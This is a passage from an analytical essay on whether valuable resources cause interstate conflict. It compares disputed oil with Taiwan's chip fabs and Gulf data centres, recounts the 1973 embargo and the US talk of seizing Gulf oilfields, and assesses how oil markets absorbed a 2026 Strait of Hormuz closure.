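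Pinghu had slightly more gas and oil than Chunxiao, so the value of the deposit doesn't explain why Japan objected to only one of them. But China finished building at Pinghu in 1998 and started at Chunxiao in 2003, and press coverage and Japanese politics differed between the two periods. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of a 65 km difference in location. It shows that a resource can lie in a contested area for years without causing trouble, until someone starts to exploit it and the public notices.

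### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier studies of oil and interstate conflict had mixed results, partly because they tested whether having oil makes a state more likely to fight, regardless of where the oil is. Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, studied petrostates, which earn at least 10 percent of their national income from net oil exports. Between 1945 and 2001, petrostates were the aggressor in militarized disputes almost twice as often as other states, but the target only 30 percent more often.

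Most of this is petro-aggression by revolutionary governments. After allowing for differences in population, wealth and other factors, Colgan estimated how many disputes a typical state would start each year:

| | No large oil income | Petrostate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Revolutionary government | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Oil alone seems to make no difference to how many disputes a state starts, but a revolutionary government with oil starts more than three times as many as an ordinary state. Few governments fall into this group, though, and Kikuta cites a later study by Jang and Smith (2021) that found Colgan's result depends on Iran and Iraq. Colgan had found that the result held with either country left out, but leaving out one at a time can miss their combined influence.

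de Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011), in *Oil, Blood, and Strategy*, explain the aggression by what happens outside the petrostate. Powerful importers want a steady supply, so they protect exporters from attack and tolerate some bad behaviour. This creates moral hazard, in which someone takes more risks because others will bear part of the cost. In data for 1946–1999, oil exporters started more low-level disputes, though not with each other. They were no more likely than other states to be targets of disputes in general, and less likely to be targets of war. The United States was also less likely to become a rival of an oil exporter, even though exporters voted against it at the United Nations more than other states did.

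Strüver and Wegenast, in *Ex oleo bellare?*, also found that large oil producers started more disputes, but that production per person made no difference. This fits poorly with the theory that oil lets rulers buy off their people, since a ruler with more oil per person can give each person more. Strüver and Wegenast think large producers' military strength, or other countries' tolerance of their aggression, explains the pattern better.

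Evidence suggests that oil near a border attracts conflict, yet studies don't find that oil exporters are attacked more often. This is probably because the studies average over very different places. They count a state with its oil deep inside undisputed territory the same as one whose main field lies in a contested sea. If only the second kind of oil causes conflict between neighbours, the average will depend on how many of each the sample contains. Kikuta's distinction can therefore reconcile much of the evidence on why states fight *over* oil, but it doesn't explain Colgan's revolutionaries, who use money from oil they already control to fight about other things.

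Oil may also be a special case. Colgan ran a similar test for ten other minerals, including copper, iron and gold, and found no sign of the same effect. But only seven yearly observations had both a revolutionary government and large mineral revenues, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

### When the resource is running out

A resource's value can change over time, even though its location mostly doesn't. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) finds that how the risk of conflict changes as a resource runs out depends on how buyers respond to its price. Demand is inelastic if buyers cut their purchases by a smaller proportion than the price rises, as drivers do when petrol becomes more expensive.

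Suppose the amount of a resource on sale falls by half. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price quadruples and total sales are worth twice as much as before. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises by only 41 percent and the value of total sales falls by 29 percent. When demand is inelastic, the total value of sales therefore rises as the resource runs out, so the incentive for war increases over time and war may become inevitable.

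Companies raise the risk of war because each takes the market price as given and ignores how its own extraction affects that risk. The government of the resource-rich country can sometimes prevent war by controlling prices and quantities, which slows extraction. But Acemoglu and colleagues show that these controls can also cause a war that an open market would have avoided, because states can't commit to future terms and arm with this in mind.

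This argument is theoretical, and the evidence on oil prices is mixed. According to Kikuta's review, one study linked high prices to more interstate conflict and another found the opposite.

Demand for compute may be as inelastic as demand for oil in the short run, since AI companies kept buying memory in 2026 as its price soared. But the world's total compute is growing fast, and new chips make old ones less valuable. A state that waits can usually get better chips later, whereas an oil importer in the model depends on a fixed stock that is being used up. The theory's central reason for war therefore doesn't apply to compute.

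The argument about companies does apply to AI chips. Chipmakers gather in Taiwan because the engineers and suppliers are there, and no company pays for any risk to peace that this concentration creates. The warning about controls may apply too. In the theory, the seller limits supply for its own benefit and can use the limits to keep the peace. The United States limits China's chip supply to hold the country back, so its controls are less likely to have that calming effect. For Chinese buyers, the controls can resemble depletion, because they make the best chips scarcer even as world output grows.

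### Chip factories on claimed territory

The People's Republic of China has claimed Taiwan since its founding in 1949, and it shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958. TSMC dates from 1987, so chips caused neither the claim nor the first fighting over it. In Kikuta's terms, the growth of the chip industry resembles the discovery of a giant field in territory that was already disputed.

If the comparison holds, the fabs should make clashes more likely, though not necessarily war. But there are reasons to expect a smaller effect than 11.69 points. Taiwan most resembles a lost land, because a Chinese government on the mainland ruled it from 1945 until 1949, when the Nationalists lost the civil war and retreated to the island. Lost lands are the only category in which discoveries reduced militarized disputes. The average discovery also turned a possible dispute into an active one, but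 China and Taiwan have had an active military dispute for most of the time since 1949. Kikuta found that a second or third discovery in the same disputable area had no additional effect, which suggests that a resource matters less once the states already have something to fight about.

The economic explanation for conflict fits Taiwan badly. States in Kikuta's data had a reason to fight because disputed oil stayed in the ground. In Taiwan, companies have invested heavily in fabs despite China's claim, and they sell chips worldwide. China would therefore not be fighting to put an idle resource to use, and an invasion might well ruin the industry.

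The nationalist explanation fits better, but it depends little on chips. Beijing presents Taiwan as part of the nation, and would presumably do so even if the island made no chips. As at Chunxiao, public anger could still make a compromise harder, for example if a new American restriction on TSMC's sales to China became a symbol of foreign control over Chinese territory.

Distance matters less here than it does for oil near a land border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, near Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters. Caselli and colleagues estimate that when only one country has oil, it adds 8.5 percentage points to the risk of conflict if it is right at the border, but only about 2 if it is 130 km away. Their idea of a border that shifts by degrees also fits a land war better than an invasion by sea, because an army that advances 50 km on land may capture an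 oilfield, while one that gets 50 km across the strait has captured nothing. The general point that closeness raises the risk still holds, since China can reach Taiwan much more easily than Arizona.

The biggest difference from oil is that companies choose where to put a fab, so fab locations lack the randomness that Kikuta's method depends on. Taiwan has fabs because of its skilled workforce, its government's support and its ties to American customers, and each of these could affect its relations with China independently of the fabs. A researcher who found more Chinese military activity as TSMC grew could not tell whether the fabs caused it.

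Because people choose where to build fabs, governments can also shift production away from contested territory. Nobody can move an oilfield out of a contested sea, but TSMC has built fabs in Arizona and Japan, where China has no claim. In the long run this should reduce whatever danger the fabs in Taiwan add. The transition could be riskier if Chinese leaders want Taiwan partly for its chips, because seeing production leave would give them a reason to act early. That would be a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, but nothing in China's claim to Taiwan suggests that its leaders have this motive.

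ASML offers a comparison similar to that between Pinghu and Chunxiao. Its lithography is an even tighter chokepoint than TSMC's fabs, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept the company's most advanced machines from China. But no other state claims Veldhoven, the Dutch town where ASML is based. China has responded with protests, purchases of older machines and a costly effort to build its own, and there is no sign of a military dispute over the town. The missing claim is only one explanation, because distance and the Netherlands' membership of NATO would deter an attack anyway. Still, the case suggests that a vital and scarce resource is not enough to create a military dispute.

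## Why did the United States threaten to seize Gulf oilfields and then promise to defend them?

In 1973, after Arab producers refused to sell oil to the United States, American leaders discussed seizing oilfields in the Persian Gulf, where their country has never claimed territory. They did not seize any, and just over six years later an American president promised to keep any outside power from taking control of the region. The episode is one of the closest parallels in the history of oil to the present competition over chips, because suppliers cut off a great power for political reasons. Declassified records also preserve much of what American leaders said in private.

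### The embargo

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and the United States began flying weapons to Israel the following week. On 17 October the Arab oil producers agreed to cut their output by 5 percent a month, and some also stopped selling to the United States. Saudi Arabia hesitated until President Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, then joined the embargo on 20 October. It soon also stopped fuel deliveries to American forces and threatened to nationalise oil companies that did not cooperate.

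The embargo was a form of denial aimed at the United States and a few other countries, such as the Netherlands. The production cuts created a shortage that affected every importer.

In 1970, US intelligence agencies had already judged some interruption of oil shipments "almost certain" if Arabs and Israelis fought again, according to *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*, part of the Pentagon's official history. In March 1973, Nixon ordered a study of energy and security. Rear Admiral Daniel Murphy, an aide to the defense secretary, attached a note to one copy of the order that read, "All major future wars will be fought over, for and about energy sources". Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put a large tick next to it.

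The Pentagon had practical reasons to worry about access to Gulf oil. In 1970, Gulf countries supplied 89 percent of the oil that American forces used in Southeast Asia. The Gulf also met 55 percent of Western Europe's oil needs and 90 percent of Japan's.

### Threats in private and in public

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was the main advocate of planning a seizure. On 29 October he suggested preparing to occupy "crucial states", and put the chance of doing it at "maybe 10%" if diplomacy failed. He favoured landing marines in Abu Dhabi, part of the newly formed United Arab Emirates. Moorer called this the "least unattractive" option. Schlesinger insisted years later that he had been prepared to go through with it.

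Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, at first called Schlesinger "insane", according to a telephone transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Within weeks, Kissinger was asking for a plan himself. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records that at lunch on 29 November he asked whether the United States could "overthrow one of the sheikhs just to show that we can do it".

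Kissinger also had a calmer reason for making threats. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting*, he told officials the same day that he would not bargain with Saudi Arabia during the embargo, because if he did, every other producer would try the same thing. He wanted the Saudis to lift the embargo first and rely on him to make progress in the talks with Israel. He said an occasional hint of American retaliation "might worry them a little". He had publicly warned on 21 November that the United States would have to consider countermeasures if the pressure continued "unreasonably and indefinitely".

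The British took such hints seriously. On 15 November Schlesinger told their ambassador, Lord Cromer, that it was no longer obvious to him that the United States could not use force. In December, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee concluded that seizing oil-producing areas was "the possibility uppermost in American thinking" (CBS News, *Did Nixon Plot Mideast Invasion?*). The committee thought the Americans might send airborne troops to Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi if the ceasefire broke down or the embargo became harsher (HeraldNet, *U.S. considered seizing Mideast oil fields*). The three assaults would have to be simultaneous to limit damage to the oilfields, and Iraq might intervene in Kuwait (The Independent). The committee expected an occupation to last ten years (Dawn).

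The committee seems to have overestimated how ready the Americans were. In January 1974 Kissinger asked Schlesinger whether he had a contingency plan for the Middle East, and Schlesinger said he had "a piss-poor one". Moorer added that the Joint Chiefs had no firm plans. The only permanent American force in the area was a command ship and two destroyers, although the Pentagon had sent an aircraft carrier towards the Arabian Sea the previous October.

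A threat can still work without a good plan behind it if the other side believes it. John Hunt, a senior British official, felt that Schlesinger's statements had been "productive" (Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis*), but the Saudis' reactions suggest otherwise. Their foreign minister complained that Kissinger's warning made the embargo harder to lift, and their oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, said that Arab producers might cut output by 80 percent instead of 25 (Time's *Energy*).

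The embargo ended in March 1974, but talk of force continued. JTA's *Kissinger Does Not Rule out Military Action* (1975) describes an interview in which Kissinger called using force over oil prices "a very dangerous course", but would not rule out force if there were "some actual strangulation of the industrialized world". President Ford supported him and stressed that strangulation was the key word (*Ford backs Kissinger*).

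The political scientist Robert Tucker went further that month in the magazine *Commentary* than Ford and Kissinger, who were reserving force for an emergency that had not happened. He recommended using it in the existing situation. According to a hostile article in The New York Review of Books, he proposed seizing the Arab oilfields along the Gulf to break the producers' cartel and lower prices. Tucker thought a government should not have to try every other remedy first if the delay would cause economic chaos. He also expected the Soviet Union to stay out because it had less at stake than the West.

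### Could the United States have taken the oil?

Congress asked its research service whether a seizure would work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Fields as Military Objectives* (1975), which John Collins and Clyde Mark prepared, set out five tasks. American forces would have to:

1. seize enough oil installations intact;
2. hold them for weeks, months or years;
3. quickly repair whatever was damaged;
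4. run everything without the owners' help;
5. protect the ships bringing in supplies and taking out oil.

Failure at any one of these would defeat the purpose. Collins and Mark had little doubt that American troops could defeat the local armies, but they were much less sure that the troops could capture the oil industry in working order. The United States had too few paratroopers to cover every site quickly, and its amphibious forces would arrive too late to stop sabotage.

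Much of the Gulf's oil flows to the surface under its own pressure, so saboteurs could easily set wells on fire. Pumps, power stations and loading terminals were also vulnerable. Saudi Arabia had some of the world's largest oil equipment, and much of it was one of a kind. The chairman of Aramco, the company that ran the Saudi fields, estimated that wrecking this equipment would put a quarter of the world's oil exports out of action for at least two years. Collins and Mark thought this might be too pessimistic because they saw no sign that anyone in the Gulf had prepared for sabotage.

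A smaller example came in the early 1970s, when unknown saboteurs blew up part of the pipeline that carried Saudi oil to Lebanon. The explosion and fire destroyed 1,000 feet of pipe, and repairs took three months, according to the Department of the Navy's *Vulnerability of Oil Field Facilities*.

Even if the installations survived, guarding them would tie down two to four divisions for a long time. The government might also have to draft American civilians to replace the foreign oil workers. Soviet aircraft could mine the Gulf before American air power arrived, and Soviet submarines could sink tankers anywhere on the long route home. Soviet ground troops were less of a threat because their best route ran through 1,000 miles of difficult terrain in Iran.

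Collins and Mark concluded that success would depend largely on slight damage to key installations and on Soviet restraint. The United States could guarantee neither. In assessing a real proposal before its outcome was known, they had identified most of the obstacles that Meierding later used to explain why states don't fight wars for oil.

The study also raises doubts about whether the United States needed the oil badly enough to seize it. In 1974, Arab producers supplied only about 5 percent of the oil that Americans used, though this figure is a little low because the embargo covered some of those months. If the country saved a million barrels a day, which officials thought it could do quickly, losing all Arab oil would cause no shortage. With the same savings, a complete cut-off by OPEC, which also includes non-Arab producers such as Venezuela and Iran, would leave the country 15 percent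 short. Collins and Mark thought even this would not threaten its survival.

Japan and most of Western Europe imported nearly all their oil, so a long cut-off could ruin them, but they didn't have the forces to seize enough of it. The United States had the forces but needed imported oil much less. To supply its European allies as well as itself, it would have had to seize all the fields in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait and most of those in Iran.

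### Why no seizure followed

Nixon probably never had to make the decision, because the embargo ended before the Pentagon had a workable plan. The embargo ended after Kissinger negotiated a separation of Egyptian and Israeli forces, with a similar agreement between Israel and Syria expected to follow. This gave the Saudis some movement towards a settlement, which they had asked for.

The embargo was also easier to cope with than officials had feared. Some tankers sailed straight from the Gulf to American ports with false papers, while others took indirect routes with the producers' full knowledge. Importers could also buy oil from countries outside the embargo, though at a much higher price. Using force would have put this supply at risk, since a war in the Gulf could have stopped exports to everyone.

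The risk of sabotage and Soviet intervention was a strong reason against a large invasion, but a weaker one against a landing in Abu Dhabi, which might have been over quickly. Abu Dhabi's oil alone could not have replaced America's imports, so capturing it would have served mainly to warn other producers. The warning might have failed, given Yamani's threat of deeper cuts.

The costs of conquest therefore don't fully explain why there was no war. If Schlesinger's 10 percent was a serious estimate, diplomacy mattered too, and a longer or tighter embargo might have led to war. Meierding's finding that no state has started a major war mainly to get oil doesn't rule out that a few came close.

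China's position is now somewhat like America's in 1973. It is a great power that cannot buy all it wants of a vital good, though smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. But the Arab producers linked their embargo to a dispute that diplomats could make progress on, and they lifted it after five months. The United States uses its chip controls to hold back Chinese AI and military power, and no concession on another subject would clearly remove that motive. China therefore has less reason to expect that waiting will help.

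### From seizing oil to defending it

After the embargo, Washington tried to give Saudi Arabia reasons not to impose another. Saudi oil earnings rose from $8.5 billion in 1973 to $35 billion in 1974. Treasury Secretary William Simon wanted the Saudis to spend this money on American weapons and invest it in the American economy, so that an embargo would hurt them too. By early 1977 the United States had agreed to help Saudi Arabia build up an air defence force and an 18-ship navy, and to train its National Guard.

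Threats hindered this policy. In May 1975 Schlesinger said on television that the United States might use "even military means" to avoid another boycott. Days later, Prince Fahd of Saudi Arabia indefinitely postponed a visit to President Ford, and Kissinger had to send assurances that threatening Arab friends was not American policy.

The United States also relied on Iran, whose Shah could buy almost any American weapon except nuclear ones. This arrangement collapsed when a revolution overthrew the Shah in early 1979. That December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, on Iran's eastern border. A month later, President Jimmy Carter promised to fight off any outside power that tried to take over the Persian Gulf. Foreign Affairs' *Getting Out of the Gulf* treats this pledge, which became known as the Carter Doctrine, as the start of a long military build-up.

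At first the United States had few ways to keep this promise. In March 1980 the Pentagon set up the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force, a headquarters for sending US-based troops to the Gulf in a crisis. In 1983 it became Central Command, which still directs American operations in the region.

The commitment soon expanded from repelling an invasion to protecting ships. During the Iran–Iraq War, both countries attacked tankers, and Kuwait asked for help. In 1987 the Reagan administration put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag so that the US Navy could escort them. The administration said it was defending free navigation and preventing the Soviet Union, which was leasing tankers to Kuwait, from becoming a Gulf power. Richman (1987) thought neither reason justified the policy and warned that the policy was making the United States a participant in the war.

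That warning was largely correct. In April 1988, after an Iranian mine nearly sank an American frigate, the US Navy attacked two Iranian oil platforms and sank several Iranian vessels. In July, an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board.

Defending a supplier is much easier than conquering one. The owners keep running the oilfields and have good reason to protect them, so the defender avoids the hardest of the five tasks in the Congressional Research Service study. The defender mainly has to keep enemies out and shipping lanes open. Other states also object less to defense than to conquest, and in 1991 many of them joined the United States in driving Iraq out of Kuwait.

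The Carter Doctrine covered attacks by outsiders, but it did nothing about the problem Schlesinger wanted to solve, which was a Gulf government refusing to sell. It also involved the United States in other countries' conflicts. A resource can therefore lead to interstate conflict even when no country that depends on it tries to seize it.

### Did mistaken fears of scarcity drive the policy?

Stern (2012), in *Oil Scarcity Ideology in US National Security Policy, 1909-1980*, argues that the Carter Doctrine came from a mistake American officials had made before. Government experts repeatedly predicted that oil would soon run out. Officials then assumed that rival powers would try to seize what was left, and adopted more aggressive policies to secure an American share. When the predictions failed, nobody reconsidered the policies.

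The first cycle began in 1909, when a government geologist, David Day, estimated that American oil might run out as early as 1935. In 1914 Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan used the fear of a shortage to argue for occupying the Mexican port of Veracruz. The occupation lasted seven months, killed about 150 Mexicans and 20 Americans in combat, and united Mexico's warring factions against the United States. Yet Mexico kept exporting oil throughout its revolution because every faction needed the money.

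In 1920 another government geologist, David White, predicted that American oil production would peak within about five years, and cited rising prices as evidence. But wholesale prices overall had more than doubled since 1914, and oil had risen by less than the average, so inflation explained the increase better than scarcity did.

In the 1970s the CIA predicted that Soviet oil production would collapse. Some security experts concluded that the Soviet Union would invade Iran for its oil, and a few wanted American troops to occupy Iran's oilfields first. The Defense Intelligence Agency and others doubted the forecast, and even the CIA did not expect a shortage to drive the Soviets into Iran. The National Security Council nevertheless persuaded President Carter to threaten war.

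Stern's criticism of the forecasts is convincing. Another example is the 1973 study that Nixon ordered, which projected that the United States would import almost 60 percent of its oil by 1985, when the actual share was under 30 percent. Stern also shows that contrary evidence was available at the time, so his criticism does not rest on hindsight alone.

But the Carter Doctrine made sense even if the world had plenty of oil, because Soviet control of the Gulf would have given Moscow power over Japan and Western Europe, which could not have replaced that much oil quickly. The embargo had already shown how a few producers could put pressure on large economies, and the invasion of Afghanistan gave Carter reason to worry about Soviet intentions. Rosemary Kelanic, whose study of oil and great powers came up earlier, accepts that Gulf oil was a matter of national security during the Cold War, but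 thinks that only prosperity has been at stake since the Soviet collapse, which makes it harder to justify risking American lives.

The Soviet Union never attacked the Gulf. Carter's threat may have worked, or there may have been nothing to deter. The CIA's own doubts make the second explanation more likely as far as oil is concerned, but Carter could not be sure of this in January 1980. The bigger weakness of his policy was that it had no end point. Stern compares it to a ratchet that could make American policy in the Middle East more aggressive but never less.

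### Would the United States fight for its compute suppliers?

Analysts now make similar arguments for American commitments to the places that host data centres and make chips. CSIS argues that compute will tie Washington to the Gulf more closely than its official strategy implies. American companies need the Gulf's energy and money to expand quickly, and Gulf states need American chips to reduce their dependence on oil. In late 2025 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security conditions.

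These sites would be hard to protect. In 2019 a drone attack on two Saudi oil plants disrupted nearly half of the country's production, and a data centre is vulnerable to similar weapons. An attacker could also hit its power supply or the undersea cables that connect it to users. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

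The comparison with oil is weaker on what the United States would lose. An oil importer can't move an oilfield, but an American company that loses a data centre in Abu Dhabi can build another in Texas if it can get the chips and the power. Since most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States, losing the Gulf's share would be expensive but not crippling. A host government also has less leverage than an oil producer. It could seize a data centre or cut off its electricity, but it would then lose access to new American chips.

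Data centres are therefore more likely to reinforce the existing American commitment to the Gulf than to create a new one. The 2026 war with Iran is a poor test of this, because the United States already had bases, partners and oil to defend there. As with the Kuwaiti tankers, an attack on American property could draw the United States further into a regional conflict that began over something else.

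Taiwan is closer to the Gulf of 1980, because the United States could not quickly replace what Taiwan supplies. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026, argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that AI has raised the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip. China wanted Taiwan long before the AI boom. Its regulators are considering a rule that would stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC, which would be odd if Beijing wanted the island for its fabs.

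If Hsiao is right, the chip industry affects the risk of war mainly by giving the United States a stronger reason to defend Taiwan. That might deter China, but it also makes a Chinese attack more likely to become a war between great powers. The United States has no treaty obliging it to fight for Taiwan, and has deliberately left unclear whether it would. Fear of losing access to chips could lead it to promise this more clearly.

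Such a promise would be riskier than Carter's because China claims Taiwan as its own territory and regards the United States as the outside force. The Soviet Union had no such claim to the Gulf, so it could stay out without giving anything up. Beijing could interpret a pledge meant to protect the American chip supply as a decision to separate the island from China permanently.

A commitment to defend Taiwan could also outlast the need for it. President Trump has said he expects the United States to account for half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that new American fabs will make a meaningful difference soon enough, given shortages of labour and water. Even if they eventually do, a promise to Taiwan might be as hard to withdraw as the one to the Gulf, where American forces remained after the United States became a net exporter of oil.

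## Can markets absorb a supply cut-off?

A country that can replace what a supplier withholds has little reason to fight for it. In 1973, while American leaders discussed seizing oilfields, American importers were finding other sellers. The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Daryl Press argue that oil markets nearly always adapt this way. The 2026 war with Iran was a harder test of their argument than any earlier crisis, because it blocked the main route out of the Persian Gulf. AI chips would be harder to replace than oil, since very few companies make them and a new chip factory takes years to build.

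### How oil markets adapt

In their 2010 article *Protecting "The Prize"*, Gholz and Press describe four mechanisms that together can make up for almost any loss of oil:

1. Producers elsewhere pump more, using capacity that they had kept idle.
2. Companies sell oil from their own stocks.
3. Governments release their reserves.
4. Shippers reroute tankers when a route closes or a seller turns a buyer away.

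Much of this happens without anyone foreseeing the crisis or directing the response, because companies with idle wells or full tanks earn more by selling when prices rise.

Gholz and Press (2007), in *Energy Alarmism*, had already tracked world output and prices after five political disruptions. Output recovered quickly in four of them:

| Disruption | Oil lost at first (million barrels a day) | World output recovered after | Prices |
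|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes in Iran, 1978 | Nearly 5 | 6 months | Barely changed |
| Outbreak of the Iran–Iraq War, 1980 | 3.4 | 5 months | Back to the old level in about 18 months |
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | 5.3 | 4 months | Nearly back in 8 months |
| Strikes in Venezuela, 2002–03 | 2.3 | 3 months | Back within 5 months |

The 1990 supply cut-off removed 8.8 percent of world oil production. Other producers raised their output fast enough to reduce the net loss to 5.9 percent after one month and 1.7 percent after two.

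The exception was the collapse of Iran's oil industry in 1979, when other producers were slow to fill the gap and prices were slow to fall. Gholz and Press accept that buyers who fear a shortage may hoard oil and push prices up further, but they expect this to stop once the buyers' tanks are full. Verleger (2024), in *Oil stocks have become truly strategic*, argues that in crises before 2022 companies hoarded oil and governments held back their reserves, and that strategic stocks became effective only after Russia invaded Ukraine. Baumeister and Hamilton (2023) find that changes in stocks, together with Saudi output, have historically helped a great deal to steady oil prices. Both could be right if stocks steady prices in ordinary years but not in a panic.

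Gholz and Press thought that only a few events would overwhelm these mechanisms. In 2007 they named a civil war in Saudi Arabia and one state conquering most of the Gulf's oil. Their 2010 article added a closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. Gholz doubted that Iran could close it. The Strauss Center's *The Strait Dope* (2009) introduces an article in which he challenged the common fear that attacks on tankers could close the strait.

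### The dispute over spare capacity

Michael Levi, then an energy analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, replied in *The Enduring Vulnerabilities of Oil Markets* that producers can pump more only if they have idle wells, and OPEC has often had few. Companies outside OPEC generally can't add much output at short notice. He also thought that unrest in a medium-sized producer such as Iraq could do serious harm, and that rerouting shipments can leave too few tankers for everyone else, because longer voyages tie them up.

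Spare capacity worked well in some earlier crises. McNally and Levi note that in 2003, after a strike in Venezuela, unrest in Nigeria and the invasion of Iraq, OPEC raised output by 2.5 million barrels a day. But they attribute Saudi Arabia's large reserve of idle wells to conditions in the late twentieth century, when demand grew moderately and producers outside OPEC were expanding. In 2011, *A Crude Predicament* said that OPEC had largely lost its ability to moderate price swings.

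*Enduring Resilience* (Gholz and Press, 2013) argues that OPEC's leaders have their own reason to keep wells idle. Each member gains by secretly selling more than its quota, and the leaders discourage this by keeping enough idle capacity to flood the market. Gholz and Press had also argued in 2007 that producers who expect more disruptions will keep more capacity idle to profit from them.

The point about cheating explains well why Saudi Arabia keeps some wells idle, but it doesn't show that there are enough of them for a large crisis. The profit argument is weaker, because a company can't count on governments letting it charge crisis prices. Most of OPEC's idle capacity has been in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, so closing the Strait of Hormuz traps much of the spare oil along with the oil it would have to replace.

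### When was Hormuz closed?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by attacking merchant ships and laying mines in the strait.

| Dates in 2026 | Events | Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February – 7 April | Iran declares the strait closed | Tanker traffic falls almost to zero |
| 8 April – 16 June | A ceasefire begins, talks fail, and the US Navy blockades Iranian ports | Iran briefly lets ships through in April, then restricts them again |
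| 17 June – 7 July | The United States and Iran sign a memorandum to end the war | Oil flows again, partly along a route near Oman |
| 8 July – September | The truce collapses and the United States restores its blockade | Attacks continue, but some tankers keep crossing |
| October – early December | No settlement | Oil exports recover while visible traffic stays very low |

Reports of tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz since July have differed widely because some count ships and others estimate oil. Only two tankers crossed on 24 August, according to Offshore Engineer's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026). The same day, the chair of a panel at the think tank CSIS, published as *The Iran War at Six Months* (2026), cited a British naval report of 74 tankers in 72 hours. Many captains switch off the transponders that broadcast a ship's position, as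 Tan explains in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (2026). Other tankers shuttle oil through the strait and transfer it to larger ships outside.

The difference was greatest in October. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that satellite tracking found an average of 0.6 tankers a day in the week to 11 October, 99 percent below normal. A week later, the shipping analysts Kpler estimated that about 14 million barrels a day were getting through, 82 percent of the pre-war level. Kpler's figure had fallen from 13.2 million barrels a day in late September to 8.5 million in early October. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported the equivalent of about eight ships a day visible by transponder, compared with 138 before the war.

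The volume estimates are the better guide to whether importers got their oil. They suggest the strait was nearly shut from March to mid-June and has been partly open since, at great risk to crews.

### How importers coped

By August the war had disrupted more than 2 billion barrels of shipments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations* (2026). Over six months, that is about 11 million barrels a day, roughly a tenth of world consumption and twice the loss in 1990. The International Monetary Fund still expected the world economy to grow by 3 percent in 2026. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from about $60 a barrel in January to a peak of $126, then fell to about $90 by late August. Adjusted for inflation, even the peak was lower than in some past crises.

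It was lucky that oil was already expected to be plentiful in 2026, with the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasting a surplus of nearly 4 million barrels a day before the war. Members of the IEA, which rich importers founded in 1974 to coordinate their reserves, then released a record 273 million barrels, equal to only about 25 days of the lost shipments. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent millions of barrels a day through pipelines that bypass the strait. They had built these pipelines after earlier conflicts and had not been using them fully.

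The largest surprise was China, which cut its imports from about 11 million barrels a day to little more than 6 million at the lowest point. This left more oil for other Asian buyers. Roger Diwan, an energy analyst on the CSIS panel, explained that about 2 million barrels a day had been going into storage, so China could stop buying them without using less oil. It took the other 3 million from its stocks, which held perhaps 1.4 billion barrels at the start of the war. Diwan pointed out that OPEC had never changed its output by 5 million barrels a day so quickly and sustained the change for months.

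Gholz and Press therefore have a mixed record. Iran closed the strait, which Gholz had thought unlikely. But the closure did less damage than their list of events that could overwhelm the market implied, largely because one government could cut its purchases on a scale that their four mechanisms did not include. Levi was right that spare capacity could fail when importers most needed it. By August, Diwan thought the world had essentially no spare refining capacity left and perhaps no spare crude capacity.

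The averages also leave out a lot of hardship. Fuel prices rose by nearly 50 percent in Nigeria, and the war worsened Bangladesh's trade balance and budget deficit. *Is Hindsight 20/20?* (Bousso 2026) describes how Asian governments imposed four-day weeks, compulsory home working and limits on travel. Natural gas was harder to replace than oil because all of Qatar's exports pass through the strait. Brookings' *Why Iran's disruption of the Strait of Hormuz matters* puts the loss at 20 percent of the world's seaborne gas trade. A market can balance supply and demand by pricing out poor countries, and this may keep great powers from fighting while other countries still suffer hardship.

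Refined fuel was also scarcer than crude. China stopped exporting it, Russian exports nearly ceased, and the Gulf's refineries were behind the strait. By August, diesel cost more than twice as much as crude. Governments worsened the shortage by supplying their own consumers first. Japan reserved its strategic oil for domestic refiners, and South Korea limited its fuel exports.

### Did the stocks only buy time?

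Bousso argued in late June, during the brief reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, that the world had been running down its oil stocks and might have reached a tipping point if the strait had stayed shut. In May, Brooks and Harris (2026) had estimated in *The timing of the impending crude crisis* how prices would climb as reserves ran out. Collins (2026), in *China's Strait of Hormuz Oil Security and Escalation Playbook*, calculated that China's total stocks equalled 120 days of imports, but that only 60 to 90 days' worth was usable because refineries need a minimum stock to keep running. He expected the usable stocks to last until about mid-July.

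Fighting resumed in July, but the crisis they feared still didn't arrive. In late August, China was importing much less oil than before the war, and Clayton Seigle, another CSIS panellist, was puzzled that it had not bought more when prices fell. Lower demand partly explains this, because it makes stocks last longer. The IEA estimated that electric vehicles and other electrification were saving China 600,000 barrels a day more than a year earlier, and its slow economy also reduced demand.

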